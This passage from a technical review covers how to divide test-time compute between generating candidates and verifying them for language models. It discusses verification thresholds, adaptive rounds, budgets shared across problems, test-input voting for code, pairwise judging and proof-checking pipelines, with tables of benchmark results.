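Let g be the cost of generating and scoring one candidate, v the cost of one verifier call, and h(s) the probability that a candidate with score s passes. If the system knew h and how often each score occurs, the best policy would be to verify a candidate only when h(s) is above a threshold t, given by

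v × average of max(h(s) − t, 0) = t × g

The lowest possible expected compute for finding a passing candidate from a fresh start, J, is then v/t. Verifying a candidate takes v and has probability h(s) of saving the system a fresh start, which would take J on average. Verification is therefore worthwhile when h(s) × J > v, or h(s) > v/J, and this ratio is the threshold t.

For example, suppose g = 1, v = 10, and one candidate in ten gets a high score. High-scoring candidates pass half the time, and the others pass 2% of the time. The formula gives t = 0.25, so the system should verify only the high-scoring candidates, which would take 40 units of compute on average. Verifying every candidate would take about 162. If v were only 0.1, t would fall to about 0.006, and verifying every candidate would be best.

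A real system doesn't know h, so the paper proposes an algorithm called ADAP that works in rounds:

1. It generates a batch of candidates, scores them and adds them to a pool.
2. It verifies the pool's candidates in order of score, up to a limit for the round, and discards those that fail.
3. It submits the first candidate that passes. If none passes, it starts another round with a larger batch and a higher limit.

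When v is ten times g, the first round generates 8 candidates and verifies up to 6. The second generates 32 more and verifies up to 12, and the third generates 64 more and verifies up to 24. Easy problems usually end in an early round, while hard ones automatically get more generation and verification.

The paper proves that ADAP's expected cost is at most 154 times the lowest possible cost, provided that a candidate with a higher score is never less likely to pass. This bound is far too loose to predict actual costs, but it is the same for easy and hard problems. Some assumption about the scores is necessary. If passing candidates could have any score, and a verifier call cost 1,000 times as much as generating a candidate, any algorithm would cost at least 250 times the minimum in some cases.

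The experiments used 27 problems from the HMMT math contests and 83 from LiveCodeBench, with up to 512 stored candidates per problem and v = 10g. The table gives compute in units of g. A fixed policy generates a set number of candidates and verifies a set number of the highest-scoring ones.

| Policy | HMMT cost | HMMT solved | LiveCodeBench cost | LiveCodeBench solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAP | 1,819 | 100% | 748 | 100% |
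| Best fixed policy at about the same cost | 1,816 | 74.4% | 746 | 88.0% |
| One fixed policy that always succeeds | 4,597 | 100% | 3,788 | 100% |
| Five fixed policies, by known difficulty | 1,584 | 100% | 799 | 100% |
| Lowest-cost choice for each run, in hindsight | 602 | 100% | 180 | 100% |

ADAP used about as much compute as a method that was given every problem's solve rate and had a separate policy for each of five difficulty classes. It still used three to four times as much as the best choice in hindsight.

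The success rates of 100% depend on the setup. The researchers left out every problem with no correct candidate, including 33 of the 60 HMMT problems. ADAP would never stop on a problem the generator can't solve, so a deployed system needs a limit on compute. The HMMT verifier also compared each answer with the published one, which a real system wouldn't have. The LiveCodeBench result is more relevant in practice because a developer may well have a test suite. With an imperfect verifier, submitting the first candidate that passes would limit success to the precision ceiling.

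Sometimes a score is reliable enough that the system can skip the verifier that uses more compute. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) proves that the best policy then has two thresholds. It accepts candidates that score above the upper one, rejects those below the lower one, and calls the stronger verifier only for those in between. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) extends this to several weak verifiers and learns which to use as questions arrive, since the best one for algebra may be poor at geometry. Without a stronger verifier, the system can still use the score to decide when to stop generating. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) weighs the likely improvement from another candidate against the compute needed to generate it. On two sets of open-ended requests, this method matched best-of-N with 15% to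 35% fewer candidates.

The same approach works within a solution. Qu (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure*, filtered out malformed steps, ranked the rest and varied the number of verifier calls from step to step. With a 1-billion-parameter generator, this method solved 55.2% of MATH problems using an average of 44.8 verifier calls, while beam search solved 51.8% using 64.

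### Stopping early and sharing the savings

With accept/reject selection, a system can stop at the first accepted candidate without losing accuracy. It can then either use less compute overall or use the saved compute on problems that have no accepted candidate yet. Iyengar simulated both options on CodeContests, using measured solve rates and acceptance rates. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

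| Budget per problem (units) | SPLIT's fixed plan | Stop early, keep savings | Budget used | Stop early, share savings | Re-plan, share savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.90 | 2.82 | 95% | 2.98 | 3.16 |
| 16 | 7.14 | 6.90 | 93% | 7.16 | 7.82 |
| 64 | 11.04 | 10.91 | 85% | 11.68 | 11.61 |
| 256 | 15.31 | 15.21 | 75% | 16.03 | 16.03 |

In the last column, the system updates its estimates after every rejection, then picks the problem and generator with the best chance of a correct acceptance per unit of budget. This raised success by 0.56 points on average over the fixed plan, about as much as choosing the best fixed plan in hindsight would have. Most of the gain came from stopping early on some problems and using the saved budget on others. The gain was small partly because no generator ever solved most of the problems.

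Sharing also helps little when the verifier often accepts wrong candidates. If the easy and hard problems again get 16 units each, with one verifier call per candidate, the easy problem needs about 1.4 candidates before an acceptance, which frees about 13 units for the hard one. The extra units raise success on the hard problem only from 13.1% to 13.6%, because the verifier has usually accepted a wrong candidate before the original 16 units run out. If the verifier never accepted wrong candidates, the savings would raise success on the hard problem from 31% to about 48%.

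Zuo and Zhu (2026), in *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute*, treat sharing a budget among problems as a bandit problem, in which a limited number of trials is divided among options with unknown payoffs. Their basic method generates one candidate per round for each open problem and closes a problem once its best score passes a threshold. Suppose a score passes the threshold exactly when the candidate is correct, and let p be a problem's solve rate, the chance that a single candidate is correct. The number of candidates the method needs to solve every problem is then roughly the sum of 1/p over the problems. Giving every problem the same number of candidates requires roughly the number of problems times the largest 1/p. For ten problems with solve rates of 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, the method needs about 29 candidates and the equal split needs about 100, ignoring logarithmic factors.

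The gain depends heavily on how candidates are scored. On MATH-500 with Llama-3.1-8B, checking candidates against the reference answers let the method raise coverage by 11.1 points with an average of 8 candidates per problem. With a trained scoring model, the method raised accuracy by only 1.4 points with an average of 16 candidates.

Bae shows that taking turns among the unsolved problems, as this method does, is optimal when the verifier is exact and the system knows only how often it has failed on each problem. A system that also has past results can do better. Bae used a related model's solve rates on the same problems to guide Thompson sampling, which repeatedly draws a plausible solve rate for each problem and attempts the one with the highest draw. On the hardest set, this raised the share solved from 14% to 27% at an average of 16 attempts per problem. The advantage disappeared when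 the rank correlation between past and actual solve rates fell below about 0.3 to 0.4, and almost disappeared when the verifier accepted 5% of wrong candidates.

The candidates can also contain useful information. On a hard subset of MATH-500, Zuo and Zhu did better by favoring problems with more varied answers. The generator often wrote incomplete or badly formatted responses to problems it couldn't solve, and these varied less.

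### What each method needs

SPLIT needs labeled problems that resemble the ones the system will face, and candidates from the generator that the system will use. If the generator changes, the developer has to repeat the pilot. With a scoring verifier, adjusting the threshold may be enough to correct the acceptance rates, but fixed test programs have no threshold to adjust. Iyengar compared wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500 using 19 scoring models. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often, which is about the number expected by chance.

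ADAP needs no labels from earlier problems, but it needs a verifier that the developer trusts and a score that usually ranks correct candidates above wrong ones. A developer can test the score on a small labeled set by pairing correct and wrong candidates for the same problem and counting how often the correct one scores higher. Chance would give 50%. In the ADAP experiments, the correct candidate scored higher in 86.5% of pairs on LiveCodeBench but only 59.7% on HMMT. On about 30% of the HMMT problems, the score ranked candidates no better than chance. ADAP still used less compute than the fixed policy on HMMT, but it had to verify 57% of the candidates it generated, compared with 43% on LiveCodeBench.

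Sharing a budget across problems is simplest when many problems are available at once, as in a benchmark run or an overnight batch. For problems that arrive one at a time, Zuo and Zhu cap the number of candidates per problem and save the budget left unused on easy problems for later ones. On MATH-500, this version did about as well as the one given all the problems at the start.

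## What changes when there is no final answer to vote on?

A majority vote works only if correct candidates end in the same short answer. Two correct proofs of a theorem rarely share their wording, and two correct fixes for a software bug may change different lines. Nearly every candidate then gets one vote, so voting is no better than picking a candidate at random.

Verification is more likely to help when there is no final answer to vote on, because it only has to beat picking a candidate at random. A random pick succeeds at the generator's average solve rate however many candidates there are, so even a weak verifier can improve on it once there are two. On short answers, verification had to beat voting, which improved as candidates were added, and it usually lost at low budgets.

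### Rejecting software patches

Iyengar tested this on 492 issues from SWE-bench Verified. A 32-billion-parameter coding agent had attempted each issue at least 22 times. A language model read each patch (a proposed change to the code) and estimated the probability that it was correct. The system rejected patches that scored below a threshold and submitted one of the others at random. With a single attempt, a threshold of 0.5 lowered the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%. The SPLIT planner chose no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

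With one attempt, a filter can only keep the patch or discard it, and a discarded patch counts as a failure. The drop from 32.5% to 25.1% means the verifier accepted about 77% of the correct patches. With more attempts, another correct patch may get through, and rejecting wrong patches becomes more valuable.

The table shows the shift for a generator that solves each issue 32.5% of the time. The strict filter accepts 77% of correct patches and 35% of wrong ones, and the lenient filter accepts 95% of correct patches and 60% of wrong ones. Apart from the 77%, these rates are invented.

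| Attempts (N) | No filter | Lenient filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.5% | 30.9% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 32.5% | 39.7% | 37.9% |
| 4 | 32.5% | 43.0% | 47.9% |

In Iyengar's data, using the 0.5 threshold for every number of attempts fell 2.6 points short of the best choice on average. A version of SPLIT that assumed the same acceptance rates for every issue did little better, falling 2.4 points short, because it chose too strict a threshold for 16 attempts. Letting the rates vary between issues cut the shortfall to 0.3 points.

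A system that must always submit something can use best-of-N instead of a threshold. With one attempt, best-of-N loses nothing. With two or more, it beat every threshold Iyengar tried, and at 16 attempts it led by 4.4 points.

### Voting on what programs do

Programs differ from proofs in that a computer can run them. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, use this to bring back a kind of majority vote:

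1. The generator writes N programs for a problem.
2. A model produces test inputs, without the correct outputs.
3. The system runs every program on every input and groups the programs that give the same output.
4. On each input, every program in the largest group gets a point. The program with the most points wins.

The vote depends on inputs that make wrong programs behave differently from correct ones. If a program fails only when a list contains a repeated number, random lists of large numbers will almost never expose the bug. On problems from the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO), 16 of the benchmark's own test inputs led to better choices than 64 random inputs.

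Ma and colleagues therefore use the verification budget to search for inputs on which candidates disagree. Their verifier is an agent that receives two candidates, runs code over several turns, and writes a small program to generate such an input. During reinforcement learning, it earned 1 point for a valid input that separated the candidates, 0 for a valid input that didn't, and −1 for an invalid one.

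The next table gives the percentage of problems solved with 64 candidates and 512 test inputs. The generators are Qwen3 models with 30 and 235 billion parameters, and the verifier has 30 billion.

| Test set | 30B, random pick | 30B, random inputs | 30B, searched inputs | 235B, random pick | 235B, random inputs | 235B, searched inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USACO | 62.8 | 70.2 | 74.5 | 75.4 | 82.2 | 84.1 |
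| LiveCodeBench | 66.2 | 70.4 | 73.7 | 74.7 | 78.9 | 82.9 |
| OJBench | 28.9 | 34.1 | 34.9 | 37.1 | 44.2 | 48.6 |
| ICPC-Eval | 16.6 | 22.2 | 25.8 | 23.6 | 29.7 | 31.2 |
| CodeForces | 33.2 | 40.1 | 46.4 | 39.7 | 45.4 | 50.9 |

In every case, voting over random inputs accounts for more than half of the total gain. An 8-billion-parameter verifier that scored the programs by reading them, without running them, ranged from 1.8 points better than a random pick to 5.3 points worse.

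The comparison holds the number of inputs fixed, but not the compute. In a preliminary test, the model produced 64 random inputs in eight calls, writing a program in each call that generated eight inputs. The agent needs a separate run of several turns for each input.

With 512 runs for 64 candidates, K is effectively 8. If a run is as long as a candidate, verification takes 89% of the compute for the 30B generator. For the 235B generator it takes about 52%, because that model uses 22 billion parameters per token and the verifier only 3 billion. A smaller search would have produced most of the gain. With 64 inputs instead of 512, the 235B generator's candidates scored 82.4% on LiveCodeBench and 47.3% on OJBench, apparently from the same number of candidates. The other 448 inputs added 0.5 and 1.3 points and multiplied total compute by about 1.8.

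Ma and colleagues also report results by difficulty on OJBench, a set of hard contest problems.

| Generator and difficulty | Random pick | Random inputs | Searched inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30B, easy | 93.5 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| 30B, medium | 52.7 | 82.7 | 80.0 |
| 30B, hard | 7.3 | 11.9 | 20.7 |
| 235B, easy | 92.1 | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| 235B, medium | 48.6 | 71.9 | 80.3 |
| 235B, hard | 9.9 | 24.7 | 44.0 |

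Searching for inputs helps most on hard problems, where a wrong program may fail only in rare cases. But the sizes of these gains are doubtful. For the 30B generator, searching adds at least 6.5 points at every difficulty level but only 6.0 on the whole benchmark, which is impossible if both results cover the same problems under the same conditions.

Training improved the search more than model size did. Without special training, the 30B and 235B models were about equally good at finding inputs. With 64 inputs each, the trained 30B verifier led to scores 2.9 points higher on LiveCodeBench and 4.1 points higher on OJBench than the untrained 235B model did.

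### Comparing candidates in pairs

When running the candidates isn't possible or isn't enough, a verifier can compare them with each other. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *V1* that models are poor at scoring a solution in isolation because they have no common scale. On one LiveCodeBench problem, Qwen3-4B gave 12 of its 16 candidates a score of 10 out of 10, although only four were correct. The candidate it chose was too slow for large inputs.

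Comparing every pair among N candidates takes N(N − 1)/2 calls, or 120 for 16 candidates. V1 uses 16, 32 or 48 by borrowing from Swiss-system chess tournaments, in which players meet opponents with similar results:

1. The system pairs the candidates at random. For each pair, the model reads both and rates each from 1 to 10.
2. Candidates that have had too few comparisons meet opponents with similar current scores.
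3. The system sorts the candidates by score and compares neighbors, preferring pairs that have not met. It repeats this until the budget runs out.
4. It submits the candidate with the highest score.

A candidate's score is its share of wins, with each comparison weighted by the difference between the two ratings divided by 9. A small minimum weight ensures that ties still count. A candidate that wins one comparison 9 to 3 and loses another 7 to 8 has weights of 6/9 and 1/9, so its score is 6/7, or 0.86, compared with an unweighted win rate of 0.5.

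With 16 candidates, checking them in pairs instead of scoring each one alone raised accuracy on CodeContests from 66.1% to 73.3% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 39.4% to 46.1% for Qwen3-4B. But the pairwise method could use up to three times as many checks. With 64 model calls in total for each method, Qwen3-4B averaged about 45% on the programming sets with pairwise checks and 33% with individual scores.

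Those 64 calls would cover 16 candidates with 48 comparisons, or 32 candidates with one score each. The pairwise system generated half as many candidates and spent 75% of its calls on verification instead of 50%. Counting calls slightly favors the pairwise system, since each comparison includes two solutions. Averaging three individual scores for each of 16 candidates would also take 64 calls and would better test whether the comparison itself helps.

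The choice of pairs to compare also matters. On LiveCodeBench, 48 comparisons chosen by V1 gave 76.3% accuracy and random pairs gave 72.5%, a difference of five problems out of 131. Most of the gain over a single attempt came from harder problems. V1 raised accuracy on hard problems from 40.2% to 63.9%, while a single attempt already solved 99.3% of easy ones.

Singh and colleagues also tested software patches on 300 issues from SWE-bench Lite. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches per issue, then judged them from only the issue description and the changed lines. Submitting the first patch resolved 26.3% of issues, while choosing a patch by individual scores resolved 28.3% and choosing by pairwise comparison resolved 33.3%. The conference version of *V1* reports that most of the gain remains when the judge is smaller than the generator. Using a smaller judge would reduce the size ratio r and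 leave room for more comparisons.

Another option is to merge candidates instead of choosing one. In recursive self-aggregation, the model repeatedly reads groups of candidates and writes a new solution from each group. Singh and colleagues found that coverage fell with every round on LiveCodeBench, because merging sometimes discarded the only correct solution. V1 with 48 comparisons was more accurate than merging at its best with 16 candidates over ten rounds, which takes about 160 calls.

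### How proof systems divide their budgets

A program can check a proof with certainty if the proof is written in a formal language such as Lean. A model or a person has to judge every step of a proof in ordinary language, and the systems that write these proofs generate far more checks than proofs.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, used one model as both generator and verifier. For each hard problem it wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, for 4,096 checks in all. Each check listed the flaws it found and gave a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The system then improved the proofs in rounds:

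1. It kept the 64 proofs with the highest average scores.
2. It paired each with eight of its checks, preferring checks that reported a flaw.
3. For each of the 512 pairs, it wrote a revised proof that addressed the reported flaws.
4. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds.

If every revised proof also gets 64 checks, a full run on one problem produces about 8,300 proofs and 528,000 checks. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest.

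Checks help choose a proof here, as in best-of-N, and their text also guides the generator's revisions. Because this guidance improves later candidates, the verification share overstates how much of the budget goes to selection alone. The guidance can also do harm, because if a reported flaw isn't real, the generator may try to repair a sound proof. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second verifier to judge whether reported flaws were real, and used its ratings to train the first.

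In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of checks by screening proofs first. Their largest setup generates 256 proofs and narrows them to 16 in a knockout tournament. Each comparison eliminates one proof, so this takes 240 comparisons. The system then checks each remaining proof 32 times, for a total of 512 checks. Checking all 256 proofs 32 times each would take 8,192 calls, about 11 times as many as the tournament and final checks combined.

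*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) follows DeepSeek's procedure with 128 initial proofs, 64 checks per proof and up to eight rounds. It describes these settings as DeepSeek's defaults, although Shao and colleagues report 64 proofs and up to 16 rounds. For easier problems it uses 32 proofs, 16 checks per proof and two rounds.

The table gives each system's verification share before any revision. The length ratio λ isn't known for these systems, so the table shows two assumed values.

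| System | Proofs | Checks | Share if λ = 1 | Share if λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | 64 | 4,096 | 98% | 94% |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2, full | 128 | 8,192 | 98% | 94% |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2, reduced | 32 | 512 | 94% | 80% |
| Mahdavi and colleagues | 256 | 752 | 75% | 42% |

The lower value of λ may be more accurate, since a generator can produce many reasoning tokens before it writes a proof. In Mahdavi and colleagues' tests, GPT-OSS-120B generated about 17,000 tokens per check with their standard prompt, while Shao and colleagues allowed up to 128,000 tokens for a proof.

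These are setups that researchers have used, and they may not be optimal. Shao and colleagues report one setting for their large search. Mahdavi and colleagues compared several, but on problems with final answers, which are easier to grade. Their test on proofs covered a single problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The full method selected a correct proof half the time, while a baseline without the extra test-time compute never did.

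Two other systems from 2026 combine generation, checking and revision. The system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, enough for a gold medal. It gives final selection its own high-compute stage after the search, and the team released the inference code, so other researchers can inspect the settings. In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026), the model drafts a proof, revises it and then writes a structured bug report. The model may be unable to finish a long proof in one response, so some of the budget has to go to continuing a promising attempt instead of starting new ones.

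All these systems use open models. For closed systems, published comparisons include much less information about compute. Shao and colleagues compare their scores with those of DeepThink, Google's system that won gold at the 2025 IMO, but they don't compare how much computation each system used or how it was divided. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether DeepSeek's heavy use of checks was more efficient.

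### More checks, longer checks or stricter ones

Requiring a proof to pass all 64 checks is much stricter than requiring a majority. Suppose each check independently has a 10% chance of detecting a particular flaw. A majority vote would almost always accept the flawed proof, but the stricter rule would accept it only 0.1% of the time. The stricter rule also requires very few false alarms. If each check wrongly rejects a correct proof 1% of the time, the proof passes all 64 only 53% of the time.

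This may explain an apparent conflict with *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which found that extra checks barely helped. Mathematicians had labeled 1,860 steps in three leading models' solutions, mostly to olympiad problems that required proofs. When GPT-OSS-20B reasoned longer, its F1 score, calculated as for ProcessBench, rose from 59.7 to 70.9. A majority vote over as many as 16 short checks was not meaningfully better than one short check.

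Taking the majority verdict from several checks of a proof misses an error that only a few of them find. Mahdavi and colleagues observed that at least one of several checks often found the mistake in a proof. When they had the model choose the best check instead of counting verdicts, the share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 46% to 54%, but the share of correct proofs that were accepted fell from 99% to 91%. When they chose among proofs by average score, they found that repeating the checks helped up to about 32 per proof.

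The wording of the prompt can matter more than either. With one prompt, GPT-OSS-120B accepted 99% of correct proofs, but only 46% of the proofs it accepted were correct. A stricter prompt raised that 46% to 94% but lowered acceptance of correct proofs to 45%. This multiplies τ/f by about 18 with about the same compute per check. As with the threshold for software patches, the stricter prompt suits a large pool, where another correct proof can replace a rejected one.

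Mahdavi and colleagues found that comparing proofs in pairs worked better than scoring them individually for some models and datasets and worse for others. One of their two test sets had only 29 problems.

Even a strong verifier can accept mostly wrong proofs when correct ones are rare. Mahdavi and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge 48 proofs by the weaker GPT-OSS model on two very hard problems. All 48 were wrong, but GPT-5 accepted seven, a false acceptance rate of 15%. Taking the majority of five verdicts didn't fix this. If one proof in a hundred were correct, a verifier with that false acceptance rate would do poorly even if it accepted every correct proof, because only 6.5% of the proofs it accepted would be correct.
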